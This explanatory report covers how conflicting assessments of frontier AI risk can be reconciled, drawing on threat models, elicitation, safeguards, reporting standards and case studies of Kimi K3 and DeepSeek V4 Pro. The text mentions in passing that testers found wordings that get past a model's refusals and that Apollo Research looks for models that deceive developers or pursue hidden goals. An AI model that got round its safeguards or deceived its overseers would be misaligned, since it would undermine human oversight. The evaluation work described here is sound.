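# Reconciling conflicting assessments of frontier AI risk

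## Who assesses frontier AI risk, and what their judgments consist of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer specialist questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, and a model working on its own could do damage that nobody asked for. Government institutes, the companies that develop the models and independent testing groups judge how serious these dangers are in a given model. Here an *assessment* is a published or shared judgment of a model's risk, together with the evidence offered for it, and an *assessor* is the organization that makes it.

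Assessments of the same model often differ, and it can be hard to tell whether they conflict. In 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model, along with one other, four to seven months behind. One institute may have made a mistake, or the two may have measured different things. *Reconciliation* means making assessments comparable, then resolving each difference or explaining why it remains.

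### The assessors

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Leading developers voluntarily let it test models before release, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel access. When Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, AISI was the only assessor outside the United States with access, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, AISI had published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

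The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); earlier reports call it CAISI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader, and no longer regularly publishes its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to transfer three of its senior officials. Other governments also have institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members of an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network only finished its first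 guidance on best practice in July 2026.

Developers assess their own models, with better access than anyone else and a commercial stake in the result. They report results mainly in system cards, which are released with a model and describe its tests, failings and safeguards. They also publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance what dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. The frameworks differ in substance. Nine define levels of capability that call for new protections, and seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. The safety case is a newer and more demanding form. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes it as a comprehensive,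 evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries, and treats it as a goal to work towards.

METR also tests models itself, focusing on how well they work alone on long tasks. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts the work of outside evaluators like these into three kinds. An evaluator may confirm the developer's work by re-running tests or checking the reasoning, test the developer's claims with its own methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. Anyone who compares results should find out which kind of work the evaluator did. If it re-ran the developer's tests and got the same score, the score is reproducible, but the tests may still have been the wrong ones.

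### From evidence to judgment

Every assessment depends on a series of steps, though assessors rarely write them all down, and two assessors can disagree at any of them. In a hypothetical example, a company has built a model called Larch that is good with computers. The company and a national institute each assess the risk that Larch will help people attack hospitals.

They begin with a *threat model*, a stated account of who or what causes harm, how, and to whom. The institute has in mind a small gang with little training that locks a hospital's records and demands a ransom. The company has in mind a skilled team, backed by a hostile state, that wants to shut the hospital down. So the institute cares whether Larch can make up for missing skill, while the company cares whether it can speed up people who are already skilled. Larch might help the gang a lot and the team hardly at all. The AI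 Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the name change, says the institute's staff cannot turn test results into risk assessments without detailed modelling of the routes to harm.

The *capability evaluation* comes next. It tests what a model can do, as distinct from the harm that would follow. Both assessors give Larch the same 50 practice break-ins, in each of which it must find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The company lets Larch try each task once with basic tools, and it solves 20, or 40%. The institute builds a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and allows ten tries per task. Larch then solves 31, or 62%. Both counts are correct, but the assessors differ in *elicitation*, the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test.

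Testers can try many ways to elicit a model's capabilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rewrites prompts, adjusts the model's parameters, trains it further on similar tasks, breaks its safeguards and builds scaffolds, but concedes that it is still a long way from showing what a determined attacker could get out of a model. A low score may therefore reflect weak elicitation. Tuning the methods on the same tasks used for scoring inflates the score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

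A capable model may still be hard to misuse because of its *safeguards*, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as refusals, access rules and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). The company sends Larch 1,000 harmful requests, and it refuses 990. The institute gives two specialists a week, and they find a wording that gets past the refusals nearly every time. Both results are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the attacker in the threat model has that much skill and time. Safeguards are harder to maintain on an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a guardrail on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after it has been downloaded.

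Assessors then have to estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For this they need to know the model's *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as web search. The direct way to measure uplift is to give volunteers a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without. Such studies are slow and hard to design, and the AI Security Institute considers it impractical to run them for every danger of concern, so assessors often have to reason from cheaper automated tests, which leave room for opinion. Suppose that gangs attack 20 hospitals a year in the country. The company thinks gangs lack a safe way to collect ransoms, which Larch can't help with, and expects one extra attack every two years. The institute thinks they lack technical skill, and expects five extra attacks a year. The test scores cannot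 settle this disagreement, because they don't measure what gangs lack.

A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk at which an assessor says that a set response is due. If the company and the institute had both estimated two extra attacks a year from Larch, the company would still have announced that Larch was below the threshold and the institute that it was above, because the company has promised stronger safeguards at five extra attacks and the institute recommends them at one. Real thresholds are vaguer, and most developers describe theirs in words. METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that put heavy weight on numerical benchmarks.

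The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop work on it. This decision involves considerations that were not part of the estimate of harm. The company and the institute might expect the same number of attacks and still disagree about how to release Larch. The company wants to release it to everyone at once, since hospitals' own security staff could use it to find and repair weaknesses. The institute would give those staff access three months before everyone else.

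The chain also shows why agreement needs checking. Suppose both assessors had rated Larch "low risk", the company because it thought the model too weak to be dangerous and the institute because it thought the model strong but well guarded. If a thief then copied Larch's parameters and ran it without its safeguards, the institute's reason would no longer hold, but the company's would. A reader who had noted only the shared rating would not anticipate this difference.

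### Measurements, judgments and decisions

"Larch solves 40% of the tasks", "Larch poses a low risk" and "Larch may be released" can each be presented as the result of a risk assessment, but the first is a measurement, the second a risk judgment and the third a decision. Someone can challenge the measurement by repeating the test. New facts about attackers or safeguards can change the risk judgment even if the score stays the same. The decision also depends on how much risk people will accept and for what benefit, so two people with identical beliefs about Larch can decide differently without either being mistaken.

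CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2 separates its results from its interpretation of them. The "results" are the model's scores, which were competitive with those of other leading open-weight models. Under "overall assessment", CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and roughly level with GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. This assessment, like the scores, covers only capability. Judging how dangerous the model is would also require considering safeguards, attackers and victims.

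In November 2026 AISI gave a risk judgment when it wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes what he read from it to a parliamentary committee. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. No single test produced or could refute that judgment, and it didn't commit anyone to act. Burnham made a separate decision after reading it, when he said that he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries.

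Specialists in risk management have long separated *risk analysis*, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from *risk evaluation*, which compares that estimate with criteria fixed beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards in making this distinction. AI researchers, however, use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. If a safety engineer and an AI researcher both report having "evaluated" Larch, the engineer may have judged whether its risks are acceptable, while the researcher may only have tested the model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and notes that AISI "is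 not a regulator".

Many assessments that appear to conflict are compatible. Suppose an institute reports that a model has crossed a dangerous level of capability, and the developer releases it the same week. The developer may be defying the institute, but the release can also be consistent with the finding. Under the two-stage process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, crossing a capability threshold triggers protective measures and a second round of assessment, after which the developer may release the model if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The institute and the developer may actually disagree about whether the protective measures work, but the headlines about the finding and the release leave those measures out.

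### What reconciliation can achieve

A difference between two assessments can end in one of three ways. Sometimes it can be *resolved*. The institute re-runs the 50 tasks with one attempt each and the company's basic tools and gets 41%, which explains the gap between the company's 40% and its own 62%. Both sides now accept that the success rate is about 40% on the first try with basic tools and about 60% with ten tries and a good scaffold.

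In other cases the two figures measure different things and both can be correct, so the task is to explain the gap. The DeepSeek figures seem to be such a case. CAISI combined scores from a suite of benchmarks into one measure of capability and compared Chinese models with American ones. AISI looked only at cyber tasks and compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The two lags therefore need not match. Only a test with the same tasks and the same comparison models could show whether these choices account for the whole gap.

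Some differences remain after both treatments and have to be recorded as unresolved, along with their source. Assessors may hold different values, such as how many extra attacks on hospitals they would accept in exchange for a tool that also protects hospitals. Or they may hold different priors, the beliefs they had before seeing the evidence, such as the institute's view that gangs lack skill. Separating values from priors is useful because evidence can change priors. A few years of police records on how gangs fail would change either side's view of their skill, if that side were honest, but no record of past attacks can settle how many are tolerable. Asking each assessor what finding would change its mind is a practical way to tell which kind of difference is involved.

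Having more than one assessor is useful mainly because assessors can catch each other's errors. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find mistakes in the original set-up, scoring methods with hidden biases, or results that change a lot with small changes in the prompt. A lone assessor has nobody to find these problems. If each of two assessors has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they share the same tasks and the same scaffold, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance that both miss the ability rises back towards 20%. Independent assessors also have different interests, which matters when one of them is selling the model.

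More assessors also mean more false alarms. If each has an independent 10% chance of raising one about a harmless model, the chance of at least one alarm from two assessors is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and it rises with every assessor added. At present, often nobody is responsible for working out which alarms are real. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that, because technical standards are lacking, assessors design their studies inconsistently and their results are hard to compare. CEPA calls the result of the various national and international efforts "a cacophony". The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that Britain's voluntary arrangements don't guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. Developers can then cite the most reassuring assessment and campaigners the most frightening one, without misquoting either.

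Assessors who compare findings too early may drift towards one another's views and lose the independence that makes a second opinion useful. They can avoid this by each recording their findings in writing before they compare them.

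## Recording each assessment in a common form

Before comparing conclusions, someone has to extract the same facts from each assessment. Suppose the company and the institute each publish a long document about Larch, and the company gives its number of attempts in a footnote and the institute in an appendix. A reader who starts from the conclusions will look for details that explain why they differ, and won't look at all if they agree. Filling in the same form for both documents first avoids this.

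### How European drug assessors fix the question

Health technology assessment compares a new drug or device with the care that patients already get. Its practitioners define each question by four parameters: population, intervention, comparator and outcomes (PICO). Changing any of these can change the answer. For example, one question about treating brain tumors in children covered patients over one year old whose tumors carry a particular mutation (population), the drug tovorafenib (intervention), an existing combination of two drugs (comparator), and survival, tumor response, quality of life and side effects (outcomes).

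Since January 2025 the EU's member states have assessed new cancer drugs jointly. They don't all want the same question answered, because the standard treatment in one country may be rare in another. A guideline from a group of national agencies, EUnetHTA 21's *D4.2 Scoping Process* (2022), explains how to collect and merge their questions. Each state has about two weeks to list the populations, comparators and outcomes it needs. It joins comparators with "or" if any of them would do, and with "and" if it needs them all. The assessors then look for the smallest set of questions that gives every state what it asked for. The guideline works through an invented case with four states, four comparator treatments and two subgroups of patients:

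| | All patients | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 or 2 | – | – |
| State 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| State 3 | – | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| State 4 | 3 and 4 | – | – |
| **Merged questions** | 3; 4; 1 or 2 | 1 | 3 |

State 4 requires treatments 3 and 4 for the whole population, which makes two questions. Treatment 3 also satisfies State 2, but State 1 accepts only treatment 1 or 2, so the assessors add a third question and let the developer choose between those two. For subgroup A, treatment 1 is the only one that both interested states accept, which makes a fourth question. For subgroup B, State 2 requires treatment 3 and State 3 accepts it, which makes a fifth. These five questions satisfy every state, although the states' lists contain nine different pairings of a population with a treatment.

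According to the guideline, the available studies should not determine the questions, which can leave many questions unanswered. *Access in all areas?* (Ramagopalan and Pannelay, 2026) describes the first completed joint assessment, of the drug tovorafenib, which had eight questions. The developer submitted comparative data for two, and the assessors rejected one of those comparisons, partly because the comparator's trial was described only in conference abstracts. Seven questions therefore went unanswered. If the assessors had started from the data, they would have asked and answered one question, and their report would have looked complete. *Second and third Joint Clinical Assessments published, addressing all Member State PICOs* (Walker) reports that the assessments of the next two drugs had one and seven questions, all with comparative evidence.

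The number of questions can become unmanageable. *European Joint Clinical Assessment PICO Scoping Process* (2025), by employees of the drug company MSD, reviews 35 published exercises, which on average involved seven countries and ended with eight merged questions. The employees then simulated the process for a lung cancer drug, using the expected views of 25 countries, and got 67 questions. Drug companies have an interest in a short list, and the MSD employees themselves wonder whether official assessors would keep all 67.

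### The fields of an AI record

Each assessor of AI risk picks its own question, and anyone comparing assessments has to work out from the text what it was. It still helps to write down beforehand, as the member states do, which question needs an answer and which comparators would be acceptable.

AI assessments can use the four PICO parameters but need others as well. A drug is the same substance in every hospital that tests it, whereas "Larch" may differ from one test to the next in its version, safeguards, tools and running time. A usable record has fourteen fields.

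The population becomes the *threat actor*, meaning whoever would do the harm, such as an untrained gang or a state-backed team. The intervention becomes the *model version* and whether its *safeguards* were on or off. The version is recorded because developers sometimes test an earlier one than they release. Tests with safeguards off show what an attacker could get after defeating them, while tests with them on show what an ordinary user gets.

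The *comparator* can be whatever people used before, such as web search, or another AI model. Even a model a year behind the frontier may help far more than a search engine, so a result with one kind of comparator is weak evidence about the other. The *outcome measured* is what the test counted, in plain terms. For example, this field would record "Larch found the flag in 31 of 50 practice break-ins", not "Larch can break into hospitals".

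The *access* field records what the assessor could use (the public interface, an internal version or the model's parameters) and for how long. *Elicitation* covers prompts, scaffolds and the number of attempts. The *compute budget* is the amount of processing allowed per attempt, usually measured in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. It needs its own field because the AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget raises success rates on its cyber tasks by roughly the same amount. If each doubling adds five points to Larch's score, a tester who allows 80 million tokens will report a score 15 points higher than one who allows 10 million, for the same model on the same tasks.

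The *scoring rule* records whether partial progress earns credit and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts. *Uncertainty* records the margin of error and the number of runs used to estimate it. The *date* should include when the testing took place, because a comparison with "the frontier" becomes outdated within months.

The last three fields concern the conclusion. The *judgment* should be copied word for word, since a paraphrase can easily drop a qualifier such as "probably". The *decision rule* field gives the result that would have changed the assessor's conclusion or action, and whether the assessor set it before testing. The final field is *who could edit the text*, because the absence of a warning is less reassuring if the developer could have deleted one. The European Commission set a useful precedent when, according to Becaris Publishing, it released the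 tovorafenib report together with the developer's comments on factual accuracy and the assessors' replies.

### The record for Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), is short and relies on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 tasks to measure how far a model gets towards turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24%. The most serious outcome in the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

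The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

| Field | What the assessment gives | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Kimi K3, released 16 July 2026 | Exact version and settings |
| Safeguards | Kimi K3's own did not prevent attack attempts; system-level safeguards off for closed US models | What Kimi K3's safeguards were |
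| Threat actor | Someone who directs the model and already has initial access to the network | Skill, resources, aims |
| Comparator | GLM-5.2 and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" | Names of the US models in the text; attackers without AI |
| Outcome measured | Progress in exploit development and in a simulated network attack | – |
| Access | Moonshot's hosting set-up restricted the choice of tests | What the institutes could use, and for how long |
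| Elicitation | Ten attempts at the network attack | Scaffold, prompts, effort |
| Compute budget | 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack | Budget for ExploitBench |
| Scoring rule | Milestones on ExploitBench; average steps and full completions on the network | How milestones become a percentage |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals in the charts; a wider one for Kimi K3's aggregate score, which rests on ExploitBench alone | Margin of error for the average steps |
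| Date | Published 23 July, updated 12 August 2026 | Dates of testing; what the update changed |
| Judgment | "Significantly below" the frontier; above GLM-5.2; able to attack small, weakly defended systems | Likelihood and severity of harm |
| Decision rule | – | Entire field |
| Who could edit the text | – | Entire field |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without once achieving code execution because the test gives credit for earlier stages. The average of 17 steps out of 32 is easy to misread as half the work, but TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The single completion in ten attempts is also weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%.

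The safeguards entry shows a limit of the comparison. The US models were tested with their safeguards off, which makes sense for measuring capability, but their public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker who can't get past the US models' safeguards might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

Other documents can help fill some of the blanks. In a study of open-weight models, the AI Security Institute used the same simulated network and token limit as the joint tests, and acknowledged making no special effort to get the best performance from those models. The same may be true of the joint tests. A careful record would mark this as an inference and name the study it came from.

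The assessment gets one record, even though two institutes signed it. They share a single set of results, so their signatures don't count as two independent confirmations.

### What developers' own reports leave out

Developers' reports have similar gaps, which have been counted systematically for chemical and biological tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and counts only information in the report itself.

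*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025: Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's on o3. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and all three predate STREAM. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. By the same count, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

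Developers could fill many of these gaps by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the findings that would have overturned its conclusions. Without the last two, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test, or what score would have worried the developer.

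The o3 report shows how much a scoring rule can hide. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the answer format, but a reader could not have known that it might conceal an improvement.

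A missing comparator can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more. They note that even this comparison is imperfect, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

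### Blank and confidential fields

When a field is blank, the obvious step is to ask the assessor. European drug assessors can be strict with a developer who doesn't answer. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that in June 2026 the joint assessment of a melanoma therapy ended early because the developer had not responded to a request for information. The assessors had found deficiencies across 13 PICO questions. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reports that by the end of that month, three of the 18 joint assessments begun had been discontinued.

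Judging by the reports from 2025, excluding every incomplete AI assessment would leave very few. It is better to keep an incomplete result and limit the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose the company reports that Larch solved 40% of the tasks but leaves the compute budget blank, while the institute reports 62%. If both allowed the same number of tokens, something else explains the 22-point gap. If the company allowed an eighth as many tokens as the institute, three doublings at five points each account for 15 of those points. A reconciler can describe both possibilities without guessing which is true.

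Some fields are left blank for security reasons, since a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, for instance, would help attackers do the same. STREAM lets a report omit sensitive details without losing points if it confirms that an independent party, such as a government institute, has received them, and if that party provides a statement about them. For sample test questions, blacking out the dangerous parts is often enough.

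Such a statement can make a result more credible without making it comparable with other results. If an institute confirms that a company's elicitation was thorough, readers still don't know whether the company allowed ten times as many tokens as another tester. A range, such as "10 to 100 million tokens", would permit a rough comparison while revealing little. If the independent party is also one of the assessors in the dispute, its statement about the company's work can't serve as outside support for its own side.

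A record should show whether each entry comes from the assessment itself, another document, or the reconciler's inference. It should also distinguish information that an assessor withheld from information that it simply didn't mention.

### The objection that templates invite box-ticking

An assessor can complete a form with statements that are true but useless, such as "elicitation: industry-standard methods". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in their reporting standard, STREAM, by asking for concrete facts. For instance, they ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test. This makes empty answers harder to give, but they acknowledge that a report can meet the standard while describing a badly flawed evaluation, and they warn against using STREAM to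 judge whether a model is safe.

A record meant for reconciling assessments doesn't need a total score. Totals encourage box-ticking because every point counts equally. An assessment loses as many points for omitting the number of questions as for omitting the elicitation methods, though in a particular dispute one may be trivial and the other decisive.

The fourteen-field record needs more than one person to fill it in. Reed and colleagues found that deciding whether a report met a criterion took some subjective judgment, even with detailed instructions. Two of the three assessed most benchmarks independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for objections. The same procedure would suit this record, with the relevant passage copied next to each entry so that others can check it.

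All this takes time, so it makes sense to begin with the fields that could change the comparison. The threat actor field can stay blank in a dispute about how far Kimi K3 trails American models, but it is one of the first to fill in when the dispute is about whether Kimi K3 endangers hospitals.

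## Finding where two assessments part: scope, measurement and weighting

Two completed records usually differ in several fields at once. The company and the institute may have tested Larch with different scaffolds, in different months and with different attackers in mind, and listing these differences doesn't show which of them made the conclusions differ. Investors face the same problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. The average correlation between different agencies' ESG ratings is 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in one agency's top tenth for ESG can be below average at another.

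Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, worked out how much of this disagreement comes from each of three sources. Two agencies can differ in *scope*, or what they count. One may consider a company's lobbying while the other ignores it. They can differ in *measurement*, or how they put a number on the same thing. One may judge labor practices by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits. They can also differ in *weight*, or how much each item matters for the final rating.

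### How the decomposition works

Berg and his co-authors had six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies and all 709 indicators behind them. They sorted the indicators into 64 categories, such as water or taxes, creating a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same thing. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category to get its category scores, then looked for the weights that best reproduced its published ratings from those scores. These reconstructions accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings.

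With scores and weights in hand, they could split the difference between any two ratings of a company. Suppose that in a given category agency A gives the company a score *a* and the category a weight *u*, while agency B gives a score *b* and a weight *v*. Let *w* be a compromise weight, which Berg and colleagues estimate from both agencies' ratings together. A's rating minus B's is the sum of three parts:

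- **Scope:** *u* × *a*, added up over the categories that only A covers, minus *v* × *b* over those that only B covers.
- **Measurement:** *w* × (*a* − *b*), added up over the categories that both cover.
- **Weight:** (*u* − *w*) × *a* − (*v* − *w*) × *b*, added up over the categories that both cover.

The measurement part is the gap that would remain in the shared categories if both agencies used the same weights.

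Suppose the company and the institute each rate Larch's cyber capabilities out of 100. The company gives Larch 40 for practice break-ins and 60 for writing scam emails, weights each at 0.5, and gets 50. The institute gives it 62 for break-ins (weight 0.5), 60 for scam emails (weight 0.3) and 80 for evading detection (weight 0.2), and gets 65. The midpoints between their weights, 0.5 for break-ins and 0.4 for emails, can serve as the compromise.

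Scope then contributes 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, because only the institute tested evasion. Measurement contributes 0.5 × (62 − 40) = 11 points, all from the break-ins. Weight contributes (0.3 − 0.4) × 60 − (0.5 − 0.4) × 60 = −12 points. The total is 15, as it should be. The weight contribution is negative because the institute took weight from emails to include evasion, so most of the points evasion added only replaced points that emails would have earned. Similarly, the agency MSCI has many indicators that no one else uses, and weight made a negative contribution in three of its five pairings with other agencies.

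Across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The shares varied a lot between pairs. Scope made up 81% of the difference between two ratings from the same provider, which probably used similar data, while measurement made up 79% of the difference between Moody's and Refinitiv. Agreeing on weights would be the easiest fix, but on average it would have removed little of the disagreement. The agencies even disagreed on facts that anyone can look up, and their scores for whether a company's chief executive and chair are different people had a correlation of only 0.59.

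Part of the measurement disagreement followed a pattern, called the *rater effect*, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialize in companies, so a good general impression of a company raises its score in each category. An AI assessor who tests one model in many domains could have the same bias wherever scoring requires judgment.

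The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. If a category could contain only identical indicators, the agencies would have no categories in common, and all of their disagreement would count as scope. Replacing the 64 categories with a standard list of 26 broader ones raised measurement's share to 60%. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. Weight contributed little in each case. Anyone who uses the method should therefore choose the categories before looking at the results, and repeat the analysis with a second set to see whether the result holds.

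There are too few AI assessments to calculate percentages like these, since no group of six assessors has tested the same 924 models. But a reader can still follow the same steps in order, first setting aside what only one assessor covers, then applying the same weights to the rest, and finally examining the disagreement that remains. This can be easier than with ESG ratings because some AI assessors publish their weights.

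### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test case because several bodies have estimated its lag behind the frontier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. AISI found a lag of about five months on narrow cyber tasks, each of which tests one skill, and a worse result on a *cyber range*, the simulated 32-step attack also used to test Kimi K3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical report, in which the company concedes a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI judged that DeepSeek's published benchmark results would imply a lag of only about two months.

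| Lag | Assessor | Scope | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 months | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 |
| About 5 months | AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 |
| More than 7 months | AISI | A simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek | Reasoning and work as an agent | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Opus 4.5 |
| About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 |

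The entry "more than 7 months" is an inference from the cyber range, where V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" fits V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks.

DeepSeek's own estimate is less flattering than the one CAISI derived from DeepSeek's data, so a developer's wish to look good can't fully explain the spread.

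Two other figures often appear beside these but measure different things. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That estimate summarizes many models over time, so it is not another assessment of V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives V4 Pro 52 points on its Intelligence Index, up from 42 for DeepSeek's V3.2. Converting that score into a lag would require knowing when an American model first reached 52.

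Assessors may also get different results because they tested different versions of a model. The data company Surge AI found that the released V4 Pro scored 10.6 points higher than the preview version on one of its benchmarks. CAISI ran its tests in April 2026, and AISI's count of five months from Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, suggests that it also tested in April. The two probably tested the same version, but a later test under the same model name might not be comparable.

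**Scope** is the most obvious difference between the eight-month and five-month estimates, since cyber is only one of CAISI's five domains, alongside software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6, which was two months older, on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, and the two were about level on the two science benchmarks. But V4 Pro trailed by 14 percentage points on hacking challenges, 16 on a software test called PortBench and 17 on abstract puzzles. Someone who looked only at mathematics and science would conclude that V4 Pro had caught up with Opus 4.6.

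Scope also seems to explain most of the gap between CAISI's eight months and the two months that DeepSeek's data suggest. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but V4 Pro did worse on the hacking challenges, PortBench and the puzzles, which DeepSeek had not reported. Whether to call this a difference in scope or measurement again depends on the categories. If "software engineering" is one category, DeepSeek and CAISI both covered it, and PortBench is a different way to measure it.

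**Measurement** matters within cyber, since AISI reached two different lags for the same model, one on narrow tasks and one on a cyber range. Unlike the narrow tasks, the range requires a model to plan and keep going over many steps. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and adds that a model may get stuck there because it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

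Even the narrow result is open to interpretation. AISI called V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, looked at the same results in *Import AI 465* and placed it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That would make the lag five to eight months, and eight is CAISI's figure.

### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method based on *item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and uses the simplest version, with one parameter per task. The probability that a model solves a task is

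p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if one unit lower, 27%.

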